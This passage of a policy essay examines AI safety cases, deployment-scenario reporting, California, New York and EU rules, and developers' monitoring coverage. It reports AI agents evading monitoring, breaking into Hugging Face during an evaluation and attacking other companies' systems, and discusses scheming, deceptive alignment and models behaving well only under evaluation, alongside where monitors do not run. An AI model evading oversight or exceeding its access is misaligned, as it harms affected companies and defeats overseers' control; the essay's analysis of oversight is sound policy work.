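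It is hard to decide how finely to divide the settings. Buhl and colleagues interpret the operational context broadly and expect that one case will often cover a widespread deployment, in which many users do open-ended tasks. A developer could stretch this into a single case for all outside use, which would leave operators with the problem that separate cases were meant to solve. A workable rule would be that two settings may share a case when every sub-claim and its evidence hold in both. Under this rule, the coding tool and the app could not share a case, but the same app in two languages might, if the developer has tested both.

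However, separate safety cases would take more work to write and review. Anthropic thought in 2024 that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages, so a developer with eight scenarios might produce thousands of pages that few people would read. It could avoid much of this by writing the sub-claims about the model once and referring to them from each case, which would then contain only what is specific to its scenario. But a mistake in the shared part would then weaken every case.

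### Where AI safety cases depart from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, but that record is a reason to use them in AI only if the field also adopts the practices behind it.

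The largest departure is in timing. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one late check among many. AI developers tend instead to test a finished model, find no dangerous behaviour and argue that they can release it. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system, so that it can influence choices about training data or model design. They also dispute what they read as a suggestion by Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. They reply that more capable systems may have a greater need for well-run organisations.

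They also object to splitting the argument into pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", because the stages of development affect one another. This is a reason not to write each scenario's case in isolation just before release. A shared account of how the developer built the model, with a further argument for each setting, would keep the stages together and still give operators something they could use.

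Another weakness is the choice of hazards. Clymer and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known flaw such as goal misspecification (training a model towards a target that differs from what its developers want) is then a hazard from the start, or only once someone can foresee enough deaths. Safety engineers would log the flaw as a hazard early and then ask what it could lead to in each context, since it may be a nuisance in a chat app but a serious danger in a tool that can run commands.

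Their example safety case has the top goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events, dangerous capability in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding different aims. For each event, the argument divides into controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, and every branch ends in evidence.

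The reasoning is clearest for the CBRN hazard. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, but they cannot eliminate this one completely because the capability comes from training data too vast to clean of every relevant fact. So they reduce the risk by training the model on human feedback, which makes it refuse many but not all harmful requests. They then add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The developer documents the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The owner also has to accept side effects, such as flattery of users, which feedback training tends to encourage.

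For deceptive alignment, the definition of the hazard is less certain. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported cutting scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They treat the remainder as residual risk for the developer to accept. But the evidence doesn't establish that the remaining risk is this small, because a model that recognised the tests could score under 1% without having changed its aims. A safety case would have to list this possibility as a defeater.

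The sketch takes its evidence from published research by many groups, so it shows how an argument could be structured but does not establish that any one system is safe. Its top goal also does not specify a particular deployment, although the definition that Feakins and colleagues endorse requires one. They recognise that engineers in older industries take their requirements from established standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks, and that many of those industries' quantitative methods may not transfer. They make a good case for starting earlier and recording more, but they do not show that an AI safety case written this way would be as reliable as one for an aircraft.

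### OpenAI's proposals of autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

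OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. Training is also a deployment scenario, since the model already acts with tools while it learns, but an operator would learn nothing about its own product from a document that covers only training.

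OpenAI plans to review the documents more strictly than its label for them suggests. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another staff member looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw might invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

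Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that this would be enough, but wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that full implementation would put the company far ahead of where things stood.

In October, after several cases in which its agents had launched workloads without monitoring, OpenAI said that it would require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatically terminate those that fell short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). A monitoring safety case supports only the claim that monitoring is adequate for that kind of work and does not cover other safeguards. The plan is still closer to the scenario-by-scenario view than the September guidelines are, because it treats each category separately and sets a consequence for a missing or inadequate argument.

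By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It also reported that it monitored frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal ones that use tools. An operator cannot tell from "most" whether its own setting is monitored. It could find out if OpenAI published even a short summary of each monitoring safety case, with sensitive details removed.

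### Cases that people write to reassure

Sceptics worry that a safety case can become paperwork meant to reassure. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

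The Nimrod Review (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, and they treated the work as documenting what everyone already believed. BAE Systems left many hazards open or unclassified and did not make clear to its customer how many.

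An AI developer faces the same temptation because it wants to release the model, writes the case itself, and knows in advance from the top claim what the evidence has to show. In a risk report, the developer can at least report any level of risk, as Anthropic did when it raised its misalignment rating in August. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead, partly because he expected safety cases to harm people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's complaint applies to bad practice. This describes the ideal fairly, but the industry that produced the Nimrod's safety case knew the ideal well and still fell short of it.

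Haddon-Cave proposed a change of name and emphasis, from safety cases to "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues briefly suggest that reviewers of AI systems should look at both a safety case and a risk case. Feakins and colleagues oppose this, noting that risk cases were supposed to replace safety cases and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. These objections do little to settle whether AI reviewers should look at both, since an opposing case could simply be a way to make someone argue against the safety case.

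The record of safety cases outside AI does not settle the question either. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Such evidence is hard to get because the accidents that a good safety case should prevent are already rare.

Supporters answer the Nimrod objection mainly with independent challenge, which the structure of a safety case makes easier. When METR agreed with Anthropic's verdicts but not with all of the reasoning, readers had to work out what that meant. With a safety case, a reviewer can point to the sub-claim that fails, and the developer has to repair it or withdraw the permission that depends on it. But appointing an independent reviewer does not guarantee proper scrutiny. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had endorsed work without examining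 it properly.

The person who writes OpenAI's dissent report is an employee too, with colleagues and a career to think about. On 16 November, the company also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims could serve almost unchanged as the sub-claims of a safety case.

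Under the access terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they will not test the arguments for the public app or for operators' products.

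Developers can also guard against one-sided safety cases by recording defeaters, which are the ways each claim could fail. Having to list them makes it harder for a writer to collect only favourable evidence, and a reader who sees ten open doubts under a claim will not mistake it for a settled one. Writers can still fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer, so the challenger should be able to add to it. Listing doubts is also not enough by itself. The Nimrod safety case marked hazards as open, but the aircraft kept flying. An open defeater needs a consequence that the developer sets in advance, such as a limit on use or a pause, and a person with the authority to impose it.

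## The case for tiers and report formats set by law

Even with a well-made safety case, the developer chooses how much risk to accept, who may challenge the argument and what happens if a challenge succeeds. People who favour legal standards think public authorities should make these choices, as they do for nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. The law would set the risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires and the headings of the report, and the developer would supply the facts.

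One argument for setting tiers and report formats by law is that they would make developers easier to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the policies of twelve developers, which share components such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards on deployment. But each company writes its own thresholds, so two models in the same tier at different companies may pose very different risks. Researchers can apply common criteria afterwards, but only to what the developers chose to write down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scores developers' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

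The other part of the case is self-interest, because a developer that sets its own limit can move that limit when a new model approaches it. When Anthropic found some of its fixed rules hard to follow, it replaced them with more flexible ones. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

Lawmakers could instead prescribe only what a developer must report on and let it choose its own tiers. The American state laws passed so far mostly do this.

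### What the law requires in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and send California summaries of the risk from their internal use of models.

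New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has substantially the same text but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, as Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* notes. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026).

The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to giving the European AI Office a Model Report. Developers that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

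| Instrument | Status | What the developer provides | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Framework for catastrophic risk | Public | Update at least yearly |
| | | Transparency report on a new or substantially changed model | Public | Before deployment |
| | | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
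| | | Critical safety incidents | Same office | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act, New York | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Framework, internal-use risks and incidents, much as in California | Public and state authorities | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule, for internal use |
| SB 315, Illinois | Passed in 2026 | Independent audit | Outside auditor | Yearly |
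| Code of Practice, EU | Voluntary, under a binding Act | Model Report: uses of the model, security measures, reasons why the risk is acceptable | European AI Office | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, by severity |

The state laws require a developer to follow its published plan, but Maheshwari and colleagues point out that they set no minimum standard for the plan. A developer that promised to monitor 10% of its internal activity could comply by doing just that. The laws are still a real improvement on voluntary policies, because they prohibit a developer from promising to monitor 100% and then monitoring 10%. California's maximum penalty for a materially false statement about compliance, or for failing to publish or report, is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

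On residual risk, California and New York ask developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The EU Code goes further by requiring a signatory to justify in detail why the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, which amounts to stating the residual risk and defending it. The signatory also has to describe how the model has been used and how it expects the model to be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A regulator could use that description to start a list of deployment scenarios. The Code's definition of "use" includes the signatory's own use, but it is less clear that the AI Act itself covers internal use.

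The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a broader release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The White House finished a framework for testing these models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without access to the framework, an operator cannot check a supplier's claim to follow it. An accord that six company heads signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

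California deliberately kept SB 53 light after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a longer report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach as an answer to a dilemma about evidence, in which lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. Later laws can then draw on that evidence.

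If SB 53 is mainly a way to collect evidence, its success depends on how good the reports are. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices that California still has to make, including how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should triage information about incidents. Depending on these choices, developers could publish anything from a few general pages to a usable account of each deployment scenario. The writers are well informed, but not all of them are detached, because after finishing the work one joined the Office of Emergency Services and another joined Anthropic.

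### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting threshold

SB 53 was tested in its first year, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

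The definition of a "critical safety incident" probably explains their answer. It includes death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls. An attack on another company's computers that injures nobody does not clearly fit any of these, even if it is alarming evidence about the safeguards.

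OpenAI did notify EU authorities. GovAI objects that after such a notification, the European rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The brief also notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the developers themselves. This is a fair point in favour of relying on developers' judgement, because voluntary disclosure gave the public more information than the law did.

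Kara recommends extending the law's reporting requirements to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. Reports of near misses would be particularly useful for judging coverage. If a model gets into a system that nobody monitors, the gap is the same whether or not anyone is hurt, and it is better for a regulator to learn of it from a harmless incident.

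A federal bill has a similar gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a shutdown. But an incident would count only if it occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A definition like this excludes from reporting a whole deployment scenario in which serious incidents happened in 2026.

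### A common format for internal use

State laws leave developers much discretion over what an internal-use report contains. To fill the gap, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a format that Maheshwari and colleagues designed to satisfy California law, New York law and the EU Code together. The format has no legal force, but a regulator could adopt it as a template.

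The format covers two "threat vectors", or routes to harm. In one, a model takes harmful action on its own initiative. In the other, an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with a model. Either could lead to sabotage of AI research, direct catastrophic misuse or the theft of model weights. The developer has to make a separate argument about each route, using three risk factors: means, motive and opportunity. The format suggests indicators for each factor.

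| Threat vector | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour by the model | Test scores; contribution to the company's AI research; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour when the model appears to be unobserved; record of past misbehaviour | Tasks and permissions; monitoring; tests of the safeguards under attack |
| Insider threats | Help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what public models give; resistance to attempts to defeat refusal training | Background checks; security violations | Number of people at each level of access; logging; barriers to theft |

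A developer needs evidence on all three factors because an argument based on any one of them can fail. An argument that a model lacks the means to do harm will weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity depend on safeguards, which can fail in unforeseen ways, so the developer should keep testing them. Maheshwari and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because models sometimes behave well only while being evaluated.

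The two routes also differ in what the public may see. A developer can publish a summary of the evidence on model misbehaviour, with redactions to protect intellectual property or public safety. The evidence on insider threats would go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, since details of vetting, access rules and monitoring could guide a malicious employee. The annex would include the number of employees and contractors at each level of access and the number who can use model versions with reduced safety filters.

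This last item might have exposed Anthropic's failure to run blocking classifiers on its contractor platforms. Read broadly, it would have required Anthropic to count the people on those platforms as users of a version with reduced filters. However, a company that wrongly believed its filters were on could have entered zero in good faith. A required entry makes a developer look for the information, but someone still has to check that the entry is correct.

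The schedule depends on changes in risk. An internal system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has already released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a new model or a serious incident invalidates the existing safety case, the developer sends an update within 14 days, either comprehensive or targeted depending on how much of the case has failed. A quarterly report can largely repeat the previous one if little has changed. Its purpose is to catch small changes, such as new tools and permissions, that together make a system much riskier than the one the developer assessed.

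Some rules concern the quality of the argument. In its report, a developer should give the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, bound its uncertainty where possible and explain why it omits any of the listed evidence. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether the developer omitted something deliberately or never examined it. If Anthropic had followed the rule on omissions in February, it would have had to explain why its inventory of settings left out the contractor platforms.

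The format is weaker on coverage. For monitoring, a developer reports what its monitors look for, how often they run, who reviews the results, and what fraction of known bad behaviour the automated monitors flag. That fraction measures effectiveness. Frequency is closer to coverage, but a monitor that runs constantly on one tool may never run on another. A regulator that adopted the format could improve it by adding the share of activity that each monitor covers in each setting.

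The standard for acceptable risk could also loosen over time. Under the format, a safety case should show that internal use poses no meaningfully greater marginal risk than AI systems already available to the public. If public models become more dangerous, the standard allows more risk, and a developer could meet it every year while the total risk grew.

### Proposals to set the tiers

In November 2026, public bodies in Britain and California proposed taking more of the decisions away from developers. The UK has no law on the safety of frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the voluntary cooperation of companies, which does not guarantee that it gets access before release, hears about incidents or sees a company act when the two disagree about safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in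 the country's arrangements, including several that bear directly on reporting:

- nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds;
- nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims;
- developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release;
- developers do not have to report incidents.

The Committee, made up of members of Parliament, argues that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. In a safety case, the state rather than the developer would then set the acceptance criterion, but the developer would still have to produce the evidence. British law has limited reach because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could still insist on evidence about models offered in the UK, but would find it harder to inspect what happens inside a laboratory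 in San Francisco.

On the day the Committee published its findings, four experts advising Governor Newsom recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). They also proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Rob Wiblin stresses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law. The state legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

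*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* makes the boldest proposal on tiers, a common US hazard scale modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it together. They would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, specify the safeguards for each level, test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

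Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. The proposal bases this on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. They could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks.

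Under a common scale set by law, a gap in coverage could be a violation. Suppose a model's level on that scale required a blocking classifier wherever outsiders could use the model. A developer that found the classifier off on a contractor platform would have broken a rule, whereas Anthropic only had to revise its own assessment. A regulator could also ask every company in which settings a required safeguard does not run.

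As written, though, the proposal assigns levels to models, whereas a biosafety level applies to a laboratory and the work done there. Two laboratories that handle the same organism in different ways may therefore need different precautions. This distinction matters at least as much for AI. If the scale rated only the model, every deployment of it would face the same requirements. Agencies would then either burden lower-risk uses unnecessarily or set requirements low enough for everyone and leave the riskiest uses under-protected.

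Other proposals would put less detail into law. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would have NIST write risk-based standards and would require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have mitigated them, publish the results and answer to an agency with power to act. So even the company that relies most openly on its own judgement accepts a legal duty to report. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who decides what counts as safe enough.

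### How quickly tiers go out of date

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and soon afterwards an equally dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A tier based on a particular test would also become a poor guide to danger once every new model passed the test. Anthropic had to replace placeholder tests within a year of writing them into its policy, and a legislature would probably move more slowly.

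Some tiers do not yet have a reliable measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, says experts have not agreed on how to evaluate loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) or even capabilities in cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction. The framework would leave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would measure. The same could happen with the hazard scale, because six months is enough time to write down its levels but may not be enough to work out how to assign models to them.

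The critique also warns that Congress could quickly pass a clause that displaces state laws, while the federal measurements might take years, leaving neither system working in the meantime. This is plausible, since the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, however, one of its sponsors outlined a change that would keep stricter state laws, and Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules.

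The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers NIST standards to prescriptive mandates. Its paper on Cantwell's proposal, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that NIST usually revises its guidance continuously, with help from industry, and that companies adopt it willingly. But this flexibility comes partly from the guidance usually being voluntary, so relying on it would return the choice of tier to the developer.

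A legislature can avoid much of the problem by putting the duty in the statute and letting an agency update the thresholds. The 2025 report that helped shape SB 53 recommended adaptive thresholds based on a model's abilities, its number of commercial users and the level of risk, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The UK Committee also expects that regulation will have to become more flexible. The US hazard-scale proposal sets a deadline for publishing the levels but none for revising them, which seems a serious omission in a field that changes within months.

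Lawmakers could also define tiers by harm, so that the tiers go out of date more slowly. A tier for models that give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon should remain meaningful for years, even if the test for it changes every few months. Biosafety levels have lasted partly because officials can assign a newly discovered organism to an existing level. Tiers defined by harm would not solve the measurement problem, but an agency could adopt a new test without a new law.

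### Complying without being candid

A developer can also fill in every heading and still tell the reader very little. Under "monitoring", it could write that automated systems review its internal use of models, which would be true whether they reviewed 5% or 95% of it. Fines for false statements may even encourage this, because a company's lawyers will prefer vague statements that nobody can prove false. Anthropic's August report, by contrast, described alarming incidents that no law had required it to disclose, and a company writing only for a regulator might have left them out.

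The best remedy is to ask for facts that are hard to state vaguely. For example, an inspector can check the claim "The monitor ran on 62% of agent sessions in October" against the logs. The rules on counterarguments and explained omissions also help, because a company that leaves out its main doubts violates the required format. A regulator could also include a free-text section in the standard form so that companies can describe events nobody anticipated.

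Companies may still hesitate to volunteer bad news that could lead to a penalty or a lawsuit. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and other developers' lawyers will have noticed. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbours" that give some protection to developers that report early and candidly. The terms would need care, because a safe harbour that covered gaps a company knew about and neglected would reward it for leaving them open until it had to report them.

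Outside audits are the more common answer, but auditors usually depend on the companies they check. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has worked on laws about auditors, notes in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) that evaluators contract with the developers whose products they assess. A METR employee told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

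California took a first step in September with two laws. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom's experts would also have the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and perhaps assign auditors to companies. Assigning auditors would do the most to remove the soft pressure on them, because an auditor could not lose its next contract by giving an unwelcome opinion.

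People who work on a system can reveal what an auditor misses. SB 53 already protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and the experts recommend extending the protection to contractors and former employees. Contractors matter a great deal when coverage is partial, because they use platforms that few other people see and may be the first to notice that a model answers a question it should have refused.

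Maheshwari and colleagues caution that a reporting framework is only as valuable as the regulator's ability to assess the reports it receives. An emergency-services office that gets quarterly summaries from several developers needs staff who can recognise an evasive answer and the legal power to demand the figures behind it.

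## How to sort deployment scenarios by how well the risk is controlled

A regulator needs to decide which of a developer's deployment scenarios to examine first, and an operator needs to know how concerned to be about its own product. A developer could sort the scenarios by what the model can do, where it runs, or how much risk remains after safeguards. Hazard levels set by law would probably be based on capability, as most developers' own tiers are.

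### Capability, setting and residual risk

To sort by capability, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and assigns it a tier, which determines the safeguards it needs. The developer does this once for each model, and outside testers can repeat the work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this approach. It requires safeguards before release for a "High" model and also during development for a "Critical" one, regardless of whether the company plans to release it.

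Like the proposed US hazard scale, OpenAI's tier for a model is the same in every setting. *Path to Astra* identifies Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Astra has far fewer tools and much less access in an app where it can only write text than in a test environment.

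A developer can sort scenarios by setting, which means looking at who has access, which tools the model has and what networks it can reach. Staff can look these up before testing the model. But this method groups weak models with strong ones, and settings that have good safeguards with settings that have none.

Sorting scenarios by residual risk comes closest to giving regulators and operators the information they want. It is also the hardest method, because developers often have only a rough idea of the inherent risk.

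The three methods can rank the same scenarios differently. Suppose the threat is an attack on another company's computers, and a developer runs three models in three settings. The units of risk are arbitrary.

| Scenario | Model | Who has access | Inherent risk | Share of attempts stopped | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Second strongest | Anyone | 10 | 98% | 0.2 |
| Contractor platform | Weakest | A few hundred contractors | 2 | 0% | 2.0 |
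| Cybersecurity test environment | Strongest | Twenty staff | 6 | 80% | 1.2 |

An inspector with time for one visit would choose the test environment if the scenarios were sorted by capability, and the public app if they were sorted by how many people have access. If they were sorted by residual risk, the inspector would choose the contractor platform, where the weakest model runs with no safeguard. The platform is the best choice if the risk estimates are right. But if the app's safeguards stopped 80% of attempts instead of 98%, its residual risk would be 2.0, the same as the platform's. One wrong test result could therefore change the order, whereas people are unlikely to be wrong about whether an app is open to the public.

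Sorting by capability failed before the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model behind the breach because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Sorting by setting would probably have worked better, because a test that asks agents to attack computers is risky with any fairly able model. Estimating residual risk might have repeated the mistake, since a company that underestimates a model is likely to overestimate how well the model is isolated.

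It makes sense to base the final classification on residual risk because, unlike capability and setting, it changes when a safeguard is off. Capability and setting are better for choosing minimum safeguards, which should apply even when the estimated residual risk is low. For example, a developer could monitor every cybersecurity test that uses tools, however capable the model is.

### How OpenAI combines stage and capability

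OpenAI now considers both a model's capability and its setting when deciding what to monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 the company began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the activities it covers, which gives the company a reason to concentrate on the most capable models. It also plans to revise the Preparedness Framework to account more for the environments where models operate.

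OpenAI's other protections shift from isolation towards alignment and monitoring as a model moves from research to internal and then external use. During research, its frontier training environments have no connection to the live internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects to every research workload in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

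Staff can later give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Monitoring at this stage is meant to detect data leaks and attempts to get around security limits. For external use, monitoring has to guard against misuse by customers as well as misbehaviour by the model.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes where the company monitors its models for misbehaviour. A summary by Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, is detailed enough to distinguish full from partial coverage.

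| Activity | Extent of monitoring |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool-using environments, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | All |
| Staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | All |
| Other workloads, for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most |
| Customers' use of tools through the Responses interface, for models at the Critical cyber level | Covered, but possibly with less context where OpenAI has agreed not to retain data |
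| Customers' use of the same models through the Chat Completions interface | Not covered |
| Less capable models, outside staff use of Codex | No requirement described |

This is much more informative than the statement that OpenAI monitors "most" settings, but it is unclear how fully some models are covered. The August requirement covered all tool-using training and evaluation of models at Sol's level or above. The October account promises full coverage only for models at Astra's level or above, and coverage of "most" settings for a group that probably includes Sol. OpenAI may have counted workloads without tools in the second group, or it may not yet have been meeting its own requirement everywhere. A regulator should ask OpenAI which explanation is correct.

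Full monitoring also does not guarantee that someone will act. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake staff at any hour. Alerts from most other internal traffic wait until working hours, and OpenAI has turned them off for internal Codex use because of false alarms. For customers, the system can pause a conversation and notify a business, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. An operator might choose Chat Completions for ordinary programming reasons without realising that it was giving up this monitoring.

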